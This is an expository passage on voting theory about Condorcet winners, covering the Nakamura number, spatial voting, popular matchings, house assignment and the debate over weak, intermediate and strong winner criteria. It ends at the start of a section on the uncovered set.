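The answer changes under Ayllón's definition, which counts indifferent voters in favour of the option being tested. In this profile, x loses to z by two votes to one, but the fourth voter is indifferent, so half of the voters find x at least as good as z, which is enough. The same is true of y against x and of z against y, so all three options are weak winners in Ayllón's sense. This definition can only add winners, so a weak winner exists in more profiles. Ayllón gives necessary and sufficient conditions on voters' preferences for such a winner to exist, and for there to be only one.

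### The Nakamura number

The case of four voters and three options follows from a general theorem that Kenjiro Nakamura proved in 1979. A coalition is winning if it can replace one option with another whenever all its members want to. Under majority rule without indifference, the winning coalitions are those with more than half of the voters. The Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member common to all of them. *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games* (2011) states that the core, the set of undefeated options, is non-empty for every profile of preferences if and only if there are fewer options than the Nakamura number.

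Suppose first that there are fewer options than this number, but every option loses to another. Then some of the options form a cycle. For each defeat in the cycle, there is a winning coalition whose members all prefer the option that wins. There are no more of these coalitions than options, so there are fewer than this number, and some voter must belong to all of them. That voter would have to prefer each option in the cycle to the next and the last to the first, which no consistent ranking allows.

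If there are at least as many options as the Nakamura number, k, some combinations of voter preferences leave no option undefeated. To construct one, k of the options can be arranged in a circle, with each step from one option to the next assigned to a different one of k winning coalitions that have no common member. Every voter is missing from at least one of these coalitions. Each voter ranks the k options in order round the circle, starting just after the step assigned to a coalition that excludes that voter, and ranks any other options below them. The voter then agrees with every step except that one, so each coalition's members all prefer the first option in their step to the second. This means that every option is defeated. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011) uses a similar construction in a version of the theorem that requires only that each voter has a best option,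 even if the voter's other preferences are inconsistent.

The Nakamura number for majority rule is easier to calculate from the voters outside each winning coalition. Winning coalitions have no common member when every voter is outside at least one of them, and fewer than half of the voters are outside any given winning coalition. So the Nakamura number is the smallest number of groups, each containing fewer than half of the voters, that together include everyone.

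| Voters | Largest group under half | Nakamura number | Most options with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | infinite | any finite number |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 or more | 3 or more | 3 | 2 |

Four voters are an exception because every group smaller than half has only one member, so it takes four groups to include everyone. With five or more voters, three such groups are enough. For example, five voters can divide into groups of two, two and one, and six into three pairs. Any two of the three groups form a majority, so if each group holds a different ranking from Condorcet's cycle, every option loses to another. With a fourth option, even four voters may have no undefeated option. If they rank w > x > y > z, x > y > z > w, y > z > w > x and z > w > x > y, each option defeats the next by three votes to one, and z defeats w by the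 same margin.

Requiring more than a simple majority raises the Nakamura number. If a winning coalition needs more than two-thirds of the voters, it leaves out fewer than a third, so any three winning coalitions share a member and the Nakamura number is at least four. With three options, at least one is then secure, whatever the number of voters. Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, connects such rules with papal elections. After several elections by simple majority were followed by conflicts between popes and rival claimants, the Third Lateran Council adopted a two-thirds rule in 1179. Under a higher threshold, however, an option can be secure even though a majority would rather replace it.

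### Policies on a plane

If a decision involves two issues, such as how much to spend on schools and on roads, its options are like the points on the map described earlier. Voters who always prefer points nearer to their favourite have Euclidean preferences. There are now infinitely many options, and most of the guarantee that single-peaked preferences gave on a line disappears. With four voters, however, there is still always an undefeated point.

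There are two cases. In the first, the favourite points of voters A, B, C and D form a four-sided figure with no inward corners, and its diagonals join A to C and B to D. The point where the diagonals cross is undefeated. It lies on the straight line between A and C, so any point closer to A is further from C, and vice versa. The same is true of B and D. Any move that benefits one voter therefore harms the voter at the opposite corner, so no move can win a majority.

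In the second case, one voter's favourite point, say D's, lies inside the triangle formed by the other three or on its edge. Then D's favourite is undefeated. Any move away from it increases the distance to at least one corner of the triangle, so both D and the voter at that corner oppose the move, and at most two voters can support it.

With an odd number of voters, an undefeated point is much rarer. Through any point that is not a voter's favourite, we can draw a line that misses all the favourite points. Because the number of voters is odd, a majority of the favourites lie on one side of the line. A short enough move towards that side, at right angles to the line, brings the policy closer to each of them. So only a voter's favourite can be undefeated, and unless several voters share that favourite, the other voters must balance exactly around it.

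Charles Plott described this balance in 1967. As Saari explains, one can produce it by drawing several lines through one voter's favourite point and placing another voter on each side of that point along every line. The central point is then undefeated. But a slight change in one voter's preferences can leave no undefeated point.

Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2024), in *How sensitive are the results in voting theory*, show how adding one voter can turn an undefeated point into a strong winner. Four voters have their favourite points at the corners of a square, (−1, −1), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The centre, (0, 0), is the only undefeated point, but it isn't a strong winner because a small move towards any side of the square gets two votes for and two against. If a fifth voter whose favourite is the centre joins them, the centre becomes a strong winner. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello prove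 that with an odd number of voters, an undefeated point is always a strong winner. They also prove that with an even number, a sole undefeated point in the interior of the policy space can be a strong winner only if at least two voters have it as their favourite.

Moving the voter at (1, 1) slightly, to (1, 1.2), shifts the undefeated point when there are four voters and eliminates it when there are five. With four voters, the undefeated point is still where the diagonals cross, now at about (−0.05, 0.05). With five, the centre loses to (−0.055, 0.05), which is closer to the voters at (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1.2). The other four voters' favourites all lose to the centre, and only a voter's favourite can be undefeated when the number of voters is odd.

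An undefeated option is guaranteed to exist with four voters, but not with larger even numbers of voters. If six voters' favourite points form a hexagon with no inward corners, a point is undefeated only if all three long diagonals pass through it. Three lines seldom meet at one point, whereas the two diagonals of a four-sided figure with no inward corners always cross.

A theorem that Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 connects these cases with the Nakamura number. It applies to a closed and bounded region with no gaps or inward curves, in k dimensions, when voters' preferences are continuous and convex, as Euclidean preferences are. If it takes at least q of n votes to replace a policy, some policy is always secure when

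q > kn/(k + 1).

On a line, k is 1, so the guarantee requires q to be more than half of n, which is true of any majority. On a plane, q must be more than two-thirds of n. A majority of three out of four voters is enough, but three out of five and four out of six are not. In three dimensions, q must be more than three-quarters of n, so three out of four is no longer enough.

Some larger electorates with an even number of voters have a point that stays undefeated if the voters' favourite points shift slightly. Tovey (2010), in *The Probability of Majority Rule Instability in the 2D Euclidean Model*, describes an arrangement that, for six voters, puts five at the corners of a regular pentagon and one at its centre. The centre is such a point. But Tovey proves that these cases quickly become rare as the number of voters grows, if the voters' favourite points are drawn independently from the same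 distribution and that distribution does not concentrate them on a line.

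## Matchings that no majority would replace

When workers and firms pair up and none of them is indifferent between two possible partners, there is always a way to pair them that no majority would replace. Unlike the earlier guarantees, which required either a small number of voters or options or preferences that fit a common pattern, this one holds for any number of people. There may still be no strong Condorcet winner, even with only two workers and two firms.

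### Elections between matchings

In the model used in *Robust Popular Matchings* (Bullinger, Csáji and colleagues, 2024), each worker ranks the firms they could work for, and each firm has one job to fill and ranks the workers it could hire. A matching is a set of worker–firm pairs in which each worker and firm appears at most once, so some may have no partner.

The options are the matchings. Every worker and every firm has one vote and casts it for the matching that gives them the better partner. They prefer any partner on their list to none. They are indifferent between two matchings that give them the same partner, or that both leave them without one.

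A matching is popular, and so a weak Condorcet winner of this election, if it defeats or ties every other matching. It is strongly popular, and so a strong Condorcet winner, if it defeats every other matching. Peter Gärdenfors introduced both ideas in 1975, calling popular matchings "majority assignments".

The existence theorem relies on the older idea of stability. A worker and a firm block a matching if each prefers the other to what the matching gives them. A matching is stable if no pair blocks it.

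David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1962 that a stable matching always exists, by describing a procedure that finds one. Each worker applies to their favourite firm. Each firm holds on to the best applicant it has seen and rejects the rest, who then apply to the next firm on their lists. The procedure stops when no rejected worker has a firm left to apply to. If a worker prefers some firm to their final result, that firm has turned them down for someone it likes better, so the two do not block the matching.

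### Why a stable matching cannot lose

Gärdenfors (1975), in *Match making*, proved that when all rankings are strict, every stable matching is popular. To see why, let S be a stable matching and T any rival. Anyone who votes for T must have a partner in T, because nobody prefers being alone. So all of T's votes come from its pairs, and we can count them one pair at a time:

- If the pair is also in S, both members are indifferent.
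- If the pair is not in S, its members cannot both vote for T, because they would then block S. Whoever does not vote for T votes for S, since strict rankings rule out indifference between different partners.

Each pair in T therefore gives S at least as many votes as it gives T. Anyone without a partner in T either votes for S or is indifferent. So T cannot defeat S.

Since a stable matching always exists, so does a popular one. *Popular Matchings with Multiple Partners* (2016) calls this "quite remarkable", given how often ordinary elections have no weak Condorcet winner, and extends the result to people who can have several partners each. The proof works for any number of voters, however much their rankings differ, but the rankings must be strict. If one member of a pair prefers T and the other is indifferent, T gains a vote that no vote for S offsets. According to *Computational Complexity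 of Stable Marriage and Stable Roommates and Their Variants* (2019), even deciding whether a popular matching exists is NP-complete when rankings may contain ties, so no algorithm can answer the question quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

### Two matchings that tie

Nothing similar holds for strongly popular matchings. Take two workers, A and B, and two firms, x and y, with opposed preferences:

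- worker A: x > y
- worker B: y > x
- firm x: B > A
- firm y: A > B

Pairing A with x and B with y gives both workers their favourites. Pairing A with y and B with x gives both firms theirs. The workers vote for the first matching and the firms for the second, so they tie two to two. Both matchings are stable, because a blocking pair needs a worker and a firm who could each do better, and in each matching one side already has its favourites. Both are therefore popular, so there is no strong winner, which would have to be the only undefeated option.

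Adding a third worker whom neither firm could hire would make the number of voters odd, but that worker would be indifferent, so the tie would remain. Larger markets can have many tied winners. In a market made up of ten separate groups of four like this one, each group can choose either of its two matchings, so there are 1,024 stable matchings, all tied with one another.

Gärdenfors also proved that a strongly popular matching must be stable. Suppose a worker and a firm block some matching, and they pair up, leaving their former partners alone. These two vote for the change, at most two vote against it, and everyone else is indifferent. The original matching can't win that vote, so it is not strongly popular.

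A popular matching need not be stable, because an unstable matching can tie with a stable one and lose to none. Suppose worker A can work only for employer x, and employer y can hire only worker B, while B prefers x to y and x prefers B to A. The only stable matching pairs B with x and leaves A and y unmatched. If A is paired with x and B with y instead, A and y prefer the new matching and B and x prefer the stable one, so the vote is tied. The new matching defeats every other alternative, so it is popular, and it fills both jobs instead of one.

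Stable matchings are always the smallest popular matchings, a result that Connor, Langevin and colleagues (2025) credit to Chien-Chung Huang and Telikepalli Kavitha in *The Popular Dimension of Matchings*. A planner who wants to fill more jobs can look among the larger popular matchings, but these leave apart some pair who would rather be together. Bullinger and colleagues describe dominant matchings, which are popular matchings that also defeat every matching with more pairs. At least one always exists, and a fast algorithm can find it.

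### One group instead of two

The counting argument also works when everyone belongs to a single group, as when students choose roommates, but then a stable matching may not exist. Suppose three students compete for one room with two beds. Student a prefers b to c, b prefers c to a, and c prefers a to b. If a and b take the room, b and c would both rather share it. If b and c take it, c and a would rather share, and if c and a take it, a and b would. Each change wins by two votes to one, so the three matchings form a Condorcet cycle.

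Adding a fourth student, d, and a second room can restore an undefeated matching without restoring stability. Suppose the first three students rank d last, and d ranks a > b > c. No matching is stable, because whoever rooms with d would prefer either of the others, and one of those others would agree to move. But the matching that puts b with c and a with d is popular. It defeats the matching that puts a with b and c with d by three votes to one, and ties the one that puts a with c and b with d. No matching that leaves beds empty defeats it either.

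*Polynomially tractable cases in the popular roommates problem* (2021) reports that deciding whether a popular matching exists is NP-complete in roommate problems, even with strict rankings. The problem is easy when the number of students is odd and all of them would accept one another. In that case only a stable matching can be popular, and a fast algorithm finds a stable matching or shows that there is none.

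### Houses do not vote

The guarantee also fails when people choose among things. Three people need a house each, and all three rank the houses a > b > c. Suppose person 1 has a, person 2 has b and person 3 has c. Someone proposes a rotation:

| | now | after the rotation | vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| person 1 | a | c | against |
| person 2 | b | a | for |
| person 3 | c | b | for |

The rotation wins by two votes to one. So does a second rotation, and a third returns everyone to their original house. The same happens from any starting point, so each of the six possible assignments loses to another, and together they form two cycles of three. An assignment in one cycle ties all three in the other, because it differs from each by a single swap, which makes one person better off and one worse off.

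Gärdenfors's proof fails here because each pair in the rival matching contains only one voter. When person 2 takes house a, the house cannot vote for its previous occupant and so cancel person 2's vote.

Connor and colleagues cite a result by Mohammad Mahdian that if people's rankings are random and independent, a large group will almost certainly have no popular assignment unless there are considerably more houses than people. *Popular Matchings*, by Abraham, Irving and colleagues, gave the first fast algorithms for deciding whether a popular assignment exists and finding a largest one if it does.

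Strongly popular assignments are rarer still. With equal numbers of people and houses and strict rankings, one exists only if everybody has a different favourite, as Brandt, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Majoritarian Assignment Rules*. A strongly popular assignment must defeat any assignment made by two people swapping houses. Everyone else is indifferent between the two assignments, so both people must prefer to keep their own houses. Since this holds for every pair, each person prefers their own house to all the others. With random rankings, the chance that everyone has a different favourite is n!/nⁿ, which is about 4 per cent for five people and 0.6 per cent for seven.

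### What remains when every assignment loses

Brandt and colleagues ask what a group with no popular assignment can still learn from majority comparisons. In their model, n people strictly rank n houses and each receives one, so there are n! assignments.

The comparisons contain nearly all the information about the rankings. In ordinary voting, many different profiles produce the same majority relation, but in this model two profiles share a majority relation only if they differ by a kind of rotation. The rotation moves a block of houses that everyone ranks at the top to the bottom of every list, or the reverse. With four or more people, over 99 per cent of the possible majority relations come from a single profile.

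An assignment of houses is Pareto-optimal if no other assignment makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. People can find one by taking turns choosing their favourite remaining house. Brandt and colleagues prove that a Pareto-optimal assignment defeats or ties at least half of all assignments, even if some others defeat it.

The proof pairs each rearrangement of the houses with its reverse. If a rearrangement gives y x's house, its reverse gives x y's house. Whenever y gains from the rearrangement, x must lose from the reverse, because otherwise x and y could both gain by swapping. So if a majority of those who move would gain from the rearrangement, a majority would lose from its reverse. Each assignment that defeats the original therefore has its own counterpart that the original defeats.

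The top cycle is the set of options from which a path of defeats or ties leads to every other option. With n people, where n is at least five, its size can only be 1, 2, n! − 2, n! − 1 or n!. For five people, that means 1, 2, 118, 119 or all 120 assignments. The top cycle has one member when everyone has a different favourite, and two when exactly two people share a favourite and also share a second choice that is nobody's favourite. In every other case it excludes at most two assignments.

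If a tied vote is enough to make a change, a group can move from almost any assignment to almost any other through a series of votes. Brandt and colleagues give an example with seven people in which such a series leads from a Pareto-optimal assignment to one that gives several people their last choice.

The uncovered set is much smaller. Brandt and colleagues computed it for all 9,078,630 profiles of five people, counting profiles that differ only in labels as one. Its most common size was two of the 120 possible assignments. They also tested 1,000 random profiles of seven people, with 5,040 possible assignments, using three definitions that handle ties differently. The most common size was again two under two of the definitions, and four under the third. All members of the uncovered set are Pareto-optimal, but Brandt and colleagues leave open whether there is a fast way to find one.

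When the three people rank the houses identically, even the uncovered set includes all six assignments. Relabelling the people can turn any assignment into any other without changing the preference profile, so a method that treats people alike must keep all six or none.

Connor and colleagues instead ask how many assignments a set needs so that no rival defeats it, if each person compares the rival with the assignment in the set that suits them best. When people are being assigned houses, two are always enough. In the example, one assignment could give house a to person 1 and house b to person 3, and the other could give house a to person 2. Only person 3 could then prefer a rival, by getting house a, and both of the others would vote against it. The number of assignments needed shows how close the group is to having an undefeated option, but the group can't carry out two assignments at once.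 *Condorcet Dimension and Pareto Optimality for Matchings and Beyond* (2026) finds that, under a similar definition, two are not always enough if people may be unable to compare some of their possible partners. The number needed can then grow with the square root of the number of people.

### Voters who judge the whole plan

In all these cases, people vote based only on what they receive. Boehmer and Dierking study voters who are not part of the matching, such as managers who must agree on which intern gets which position. Each manager names an ideal matching and judges every other matching by how much it overlaps with that one.

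In their first version, a manager prefers whichever plan shares more intern–position pairs with the ideal. An undefeated plan may then not exist. Suppose there are three positions, each with one internal and one external applicant, and five managers have these ideals:

| | position 1 | position 2 | position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| manager 1 | internal | external | external |
| manager 2 | external | internal | external |
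| manager 3 | external | external | internal |
| managers 4 and 5 | internal | internal | internal |

For each position, three of the five managers want the internal applicant. Any plan that gives a position to an external applicant, or leaves it vacant, therefore loses to the same plan with the internal applicant in that position. The only other plan appoints three internal applicants, and it loses to the plan that appoints three external applicants. Managers 1, 2 and 3 each agree with the all-internal plan about one position and the all-external plan about two, and they outvote managers 4 and 5. Every plan therefore loses to another.

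Boehmer and Dierking prove that in this version, deciding whether a weak winner exists is coNP-hard, as is deciding whether a strong winner exists. Even checking whether a given plan is a winner of either kind is coNP-complete. Someone who finds a rival that defeats the plan can quickly prove that it is not a weak winner, but no algorithm can settle every case quickly unless P = NP.

The proof for weak winners starts from a problem already known to be hard: deciding whether there is some other plan that every one of k managers prefers to plan M. It then adds k − 1 managers whose ideal is M. Another plan can now defeat M only if all k original managers prefer it, so a fast test for weak winners would also solve the original problem fast. For strong winners, the proof adds k managers instead, so another plan needs the support of all the original managers just to tie with M.

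Checking whether a matching of workers and firms is popular is much easier, because each pair in a rival matching contributes its own votes, as in Gärdenfors's proof. An algorithm can score every possible pair by the votes it would add or take away, then find the rival with the highest total, which is a standard problem with a fast solution. A manager's vote can't be split up this way because it depends on the whole plan.

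Boehmer and Dierking also consider managers who only approve or disapprove of each plan. A manager might approve any plan that includes at least one pair from the ideal, or any plan that omits no more than a fixed number of the ideal's pairs. Managers who approve both of two plans, or neither, are indifferent between them. One plan therefore defeats another exactly when more managers approve it than the other, so the weak winners are the plans with the most approvals, and at least one always exists.

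| Managers' preferences | Does a weak winner exist? | Does a strong winner exist? | Is a given plan a winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| prefer more pairs in common | hard to decide | hard to decide | hard to check |
| approve or disapprove | always | hard to decide | hard to check |

A strong winner exists only if a single plan has more approvals than any other, and deciding whether this is so is again coNP-hard.

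## The case for demanding victories as well as no defeats

If a group counts every undefeated option as a winner, it may have many tied winners, as in large matching markets, or a winner that has not defeated anything. Some theorists therefore want a winner to defeat other options as well as be undefeated. The strictest recognise only strong Condorcet winners, which defeat every rival. A more recent proposal requires at least one victory.

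### A majority over every rival

A profile has at most one strong winner, so a group that finds one needs no tie-break. The group can also tell the supporters of any other option that more voters preferred the winner to that option than the reverse. And a strong winner cannot be a strong Condorcet loser, an option that every other option defeats.

Barberà and Bossert regard two criteria as almost universally accepted. A voting rule should choose only the strong winner if there is one, and it should never choose a strong loser.

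These criteria often do not narrow the choice. In the four-voter example, x defeats z, z defeats y, and x ties y, so no option is a strong winner or a strong loser. A rule could elect z without violating either criterion, even though three of the four voters prefer x to z.

An obvious way to cover more profiles is to put "weak" in place of "strong":

- **Weak winner criterion:** if there are weak Condorcet winners, choose only from among them.
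- **Weak loser criterion:** never choose a weak Condorcet loser, which is an option that defeats no other.

Barberà and Bossert's main objection to the weak notions is that these two criteria can contradict each other.

### Options that are both winners and losers

An option is both a weak winner and a weak loser exactly when it ties every other option, because it then has no defeats and no victories. If there are only two options and two voters disagree about them, both options are weak winners and weak losers. The winner criterion allows choosing either, but the loser criterion rules out both.

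In the six-voter profile, x ties with each of y, z and w, which beat one another in a cycle. So x is both the only weak winner and the only weak loser. The winner criterion requires the group to choose x, and the loser criterion forbids it.

The two criteria can both be met even when one option ties all the others. When the six housemates chose a thermostat setting, 19 degrees tied every other setting. But 18 and 20 were also undefeated, and each beat at least one other setting, so choosing either would satisfy both criteria. The criteria contradict each other only if every weak winner is also a weak loser, which is how the abstract of the journal version of Barberà and Bossert's paper states the problem.

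Such cases can persist even when voters' preferences have a reasonable structure. Barberà and Bossert show this using a version of single-peaked preferences for decisions about several issues. Each option is a point on a grid, with one coordinate for each issue, and distance is measured along the grid lines. If option b lies on a shortest route from a voter's favourite to option c, the voter must prefer b to c. With only one issue, this is the same as being single-peaked on a line.

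In their example, the grid has five levels on each of two issues, which could be spending on schools and spending on roads. The options are:

- x, at (1, 1), with the lowest spending on both
- v, at (5, 5), with the highest spending on both
- y, at (1, 5), and w, at (5, 1), with high spending on only one
- z, at any of the nine points in the middle of the grid

The voters have the same rankings as in the six-voter profile, with v added. Voters 1 to 3, who rank x first, put v last, and voters 4 to 6, who rank x last, put v first. The options x and v therefore each tie every other option three to three, while y, z and w still form a cycle. So x and v are the only weak winners and the only weak losers.

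These rankings meet the condition. Every option lies on a shortest route between x and v, so a voter whose favourite is x must rank v last, and vice versa. But none of y, z and w lies on a shortest route from x or v to another of the three, so these voters can rank y, z and w in any order, including orders that produce a cycle.

Barberà and Bossert show that the example works with z at any of nine points, but it requires as many voters to rank x first as rank it last. The example proves that multidimensional single-peakedness does not prevent the contradiction, but it does not show how often the contradiction would occur.

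Another of their examples supports a weaker conclusion. It assumes that, for any three options, at most one voter can tell all three apart. One voter ranks x > y > z, and the other ranks z first and is indifferent between x and y. Then x defeats y by one vote to none, and z ties both. The weak winners are x and z, and z is also a weak loser. A group could still satisfy both criteria by choosing x, so this case shows only that some weak winners may have no victories.

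### Reversed ballots and clones

*The Schulze Method of Voting* adds two objections to the weak winner criterion, neither of which involves a criterion for losers.

The first requirement, reversal symmetry, is that an option that is the sole winner should not be the sole winner again when every voter's ranking is reversed. Otherwise the rule would identify the same option as both the best and the worst. In the six-voter profile, option x is the only weak winner both before and after the reversal, so a rule that meets the weak winner criterion must choose x alone both times, which violates reversal symmetry.

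This is more serious if someone chooses x because it is the best option than if they choose it because no majority would replace it. It is strange for x to remain the best when everyone's opinions are reversed, but all of x's comparisons are still ties after the reversal, so there is still no majority that would replace it.

The other objection concerns clones, options so similar that every voter ranks them next to one another. Suppose that a town must choose between a park and a library, and its six voters are evenly divided, so both options are undefeated. The library's supporters then replace their proposal with three versions of it, y, z and w. If the voters' rankings are those in the six-voter profile, with the park as x, everyone ranks the park first or last, so the three versions are clones. Each still ties the park, but each also loses to another version, so the park is now the only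 undefeated option.

Independence of clones requires that if a winning option is replaced by clones, at least one of them is among the winners. A rule that meets the weak winner criterion can't always satisfy this. In the original vote, it must select the park, the library or both. If it selects the library, replacing the library with three clones can force it to select only the park, and the same holds with the park and library swapped.

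Strong winners do not raise this problem. The park and the library tie, so neither is a strong winner, and the strong winner criterion does not restrict the choice with or without the clones. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares chains of pairwise results, satisfies the strong winner criterion, reversal symmetry and independence of clones.

### Requiring one victory

Barberà and Bossert propose a notion between the weak and the strong, in a paper whose journal version Barberà and Bossert published in March 2025. An option x is an intermediate Condorcet winner if

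n(x,y) ≥ n(y,x) for every other option y, and n(x,y) > n(y,x) for at least one.

An intermediate Condorcet winner is an option that defeats at least one other option and loses to none. An intermediate Condorcet loser is an option that loses to at least one other and defeats none. Every strong winner with at least one rival is an intermediate winner, and every intermediate winner is a weak winner.

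Under this proposal, no option can be both an intermediate winner and an intermediate loser, because a winner has a victory and a loser has none. If all the rankings are reversed, an intermediate winner loses to every option it used to defeat, so it cannot remain an intermediate winner. The proposal therefore avoids the objection about reversed ballots.

A profile can have several intermediate winners. In the two-voter profile, x and y both qualify, but x defeats two rivals and y defeats only one. Barberà and Bossert therefore define a maximal intermediate winner as an intermediate winner with at least as many victories as any other, which in this profile is only x.

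Requiring a winner to defeat at least one other option rarely leaves no winner. Barberà and Bossert prove that if there is no intermediate winner, either all the options tie one another or some of them form a cycle.

To see why, suppose there is no intermediate winner and the options do not all tie. Then some option x₂ defeats another option x₁. Since x₂ has a victory but is not an intermediate winner, some option x₃ must defeat it. Then x₃ has a victory too, so some option must defeat it, and so on. With finitely many options, this sequence must complete a cycle, as in the earlier arguments. The same proof with every comparison reversed works for intermediate losers.

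If the majority relation is acyclic, an intermediate winner exists unless every comparison is a tie. The relation is acyclic when preferences are single-peaked on a line, for any number of voters, and when four voters rank three options without indifference.

The theorem also limits the main objection to weak winners. The weak winner and weak loser criteria contradict each other only when there are weak winners but no intermediate ones. Apart from complete ties, this happens only if there is a cycle. The example about schools and roads therefore needed two issues, since single-peaked preferences on one line never produce a cycle.

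Requiring a victory can exclude a reasonable compromise. In the thermostat example, 18 and 20 are intermediate winners and 19 is not, but 18 defeats only 17 and 20 defeats only 21. Since 18, 19 and 20 all tie one another, the housemates would be rejecting 19 because it doesn't defeat 17 or 21, neither of which defeats any of the three.

*Recursive Borda Aggregation* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) describes two established voting rules that treat weak Condorcet winners differently. Both give each option a score equal to the total votes for it in all its comparisons minus the total against it. The scores always add up to zero, so the average is zero, which is also the score of an option that ties every other. The strict Nanson rule removes every option that scores below average and then recalculates the scores, while the Nanson rule also removes options that score exactly the average. Both stop when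 all remaining options have the same score.

The thermostat scores are −2 for 17, 2 for 18, 0 for 19, 4 for 20 and −4 for 21. The strict Nanson rule removes only 17 and 21, leaving 18, 19 and 20 as joint winners. The Nanson rule also removes 19, leaving 18 and 20. Goto and Nakada show that the strict rule always keeps intermediate winners among the top options, but that the Nanson rule does not, even though it removes options like 19.

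Requiring a victory does not solve the problem of clones either. Suppose that three voters rank a > b > c and three rank b > a > c. Then a and b tie, and both defeat c, so both are intermediate winners. If three clones that form a cycle replace a, each of them loses to another, and b becomes the only intermediate winner. Likewise, if three such clones replace b, a becomes the only intermediate winner. A rule that always chooses from the intermediate winners when there are any therefore violates independence of clones, for the same reason that a rule that always chooses from the weak winners does. Only the strong winner criterion avoids this objection.

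### Three tests

Barberà and Bossert assess intermediate winners and maximal intermediate winners by three properties. They treat each notion as a rule that selects every option of that kind, and apply the rule only where at least one such option exists.

The first property is that the rule never selects an option if every voter prefers the same alternative to it. Both notions satisfy this, because that alternative defeats the option, and a defeated option cannot be an intermediate winner of either kind.

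The second is that adding an option that every voter ranks last does not change the selection. The set of intermediate winners can change in this case. Without w, the two-voter profile has voter 1 ranking x > z > y and voter 2 ranking y > x > z. Here x defeats z and ties y, while y ties both of its rivals, so only x is an intermediate winner. Adding w at the bottom of both rankings gives y a victory and makes it an intermediate winner. The set of maximal intermediate winners stays the same because every existing option gains exactly one victory. In the example, x has one victory to y's none before w is added, and two to y's one afterward.

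The third property, pairwise justifiability, requires that an option that stops being selected has lost ground to some other option in at least one voter's ranking. Losing ground means falling from above the other option to level with it or below it, or from level to below. According to *Condorcet consistency and pairwise justifiability under variable agendas* (2025), pairwise justifiability is equivalent to Condorcet consistency for rules that treat all voters equally and all options equally, on a class of domains that includes the domain of all possible preferences and the domain of single-peaked preferences.

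Intermediate winners satisfy pairwise justifiability. If no voter lowers an intermediate winner relative to any other option, it keeps its victories and still has no defeats. Selecting only the maximal intermediate winners can violate pairwise justifiability. Suppose that voter 1 ranks x > z > y > w and voter 2 ranks y > w > x > z. Both x and y are undefeated, and each has one victory, x over z and y over w. If voter 1 then moves y above z, y gains a second victory and becomes the only maximal intermediate winner. So x is no longer selected, even though neither voter has changed how x compares with any other option.

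Barberà and Bossert do not choose between the two notions. They see an advantage in intermediate winners because an option's status depends only on its own comparisons, but they also think it important that adding a hopeless option should not affect the choice.

Weak winners pass all three tests. An option that everyone ranks below another is defeated, so it is not a weak winner. An option that everyone ranks last cannot defeat anything, so adding it neither removes a weak winner nor creates one. An undefeated option remains undefeated if it does not fall relative to any other option in anyone's ranking. Strong winners pass all three tests for similar reasons.

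| Property | Strong | Weak | Intermediate | Maximal intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never selects an option that everyone ranks below another | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ignores an added option that everyone ranks last | yes | yes | no | yes |
| drops an option only if it loses ground | yes | yes | yes | no |

Adding an option that every voter ranks last can have a larger effect than the table suggests. Suppose such an option, u, joins the six-voter profile. Then x defeats u by six votes to none and still ties the others, while y, z and w each still lose to another option. So x is the only intermediate winner, and therefore the only maximal one. The tests did not cover this case because there was no intermediate winner before u joined. If x was a poor choice because it had no victories, it is hard to see why beating u should make it the required choice.

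### Whether a winner criterion needs a loser criterion

The conflict between weak winners and weak losers is an objection to the weak winner criterion only if a group must also accept the weak loser criterion, and there are good reasons not to accept it. When all options tie, all are weak losers, so the weak loser criterion rules out every option. No rule that always selects something can satisfy it, whether or not the rule satisfies the weak winner criterion.

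Even with the strong criteria, a rule can satisfy one and fail the other. Holliday (2026) notes in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement* that the minimax rule always elects a strong winner when there is one but sometimes elects a strong loser. The Borda count, which scores options by their positions in voters' rankings, never elects a strong loser but may reject a strong winner.

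Some rules satisfy both strong criteria, but Holliday proves that doing so has a cost. No such rule can also meet the following two conditions:

- **Positive involvement:** if an option wins and a new voter who ranks it first joins, it still wins.
- **Resolvability:** if several options tie for the win, adding a single voter can make any one of them the sole winner.

Any three of the four requirements are compatible. The proof uses profiles with five candidates, and the result still holds if more new voters may be needed to break a tie, up to some fixed number. This means that a conflict with other attractive requirements is not by itself a reason to reject a criterion for winners. The strong criteria are still less troublesome than the weak ones, which can contradict each other without any further conditions.

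A group that wants some protection against weak losers could adopt the milder criterion proposed in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, which excludes weak losers unless they are also weak winners. The paper pairs this with a milder criterion for winners, which requires every weak winner to be among the potential winners but allows other options to be potential winners too. The Schulze method satisfies both criteria and never makes a weak loser the sole winner. In the six-voter profile, it leaves all four options as potential winners.

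Barberà and Bossert have a response that doesn't depend on the loser criterion. They consider it inappropriate to give an option special status if its record is as much a loser's as a winner's. This is persuasive if a winner should have positive support from a majority. It is less persuasive if the aim is to find an option that no majority would replace, since x is the only option in the six-voter profile that meets that standard.

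Barberà and Bossert allow the choice of x, because they explicitly let a rule select weak winners when there are no intermediate ones. The rules they recommend can do this. These rules select all the intermediate winners if there are any. Otherwise, they remove the intermediate losers and apply another method, such as the Borda count, to the remaining options.

The rule must repeat the removal because taking out one loser can turn another option into one. Suppose three voters have the rankings x > y > z > w > v, y > z > x > w > v and w > z > x > y > v. At first v is the only intermediate loser, and w is not one because it defeats v. After v is removed, w loses to each of the other three by two votes to one, so the rule must remove it too. The remaining options, x, y and z, form a cycle.

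Removing intermediate losers cannot create a new intermediate winner. An intermediate loser defeats nothing, so any option that is undefeated after the removal was also undefeated before it. The option's victories over the remaining options also counted before the removal.

The six-voter profile has no intermediate winners or losers, so all four options go forward to the second method, which may select x. The weak winner criterion would require x. The intermediate criteria would also permit y, although four of the six voters prefer w to y.

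## The case for choosing from the uncovered set

Sometimes every option loses to another by a majority. None of the criteria for winners discussed so far then applies, so a group that relies on them needs a separate method. Supporters of the uncovered set offer a single test for all cases, which at least one option always passes.

The test is easiest to study in tournaments, where there are no ties and so no difference between weak and strong Condorcet winners.

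### Covering

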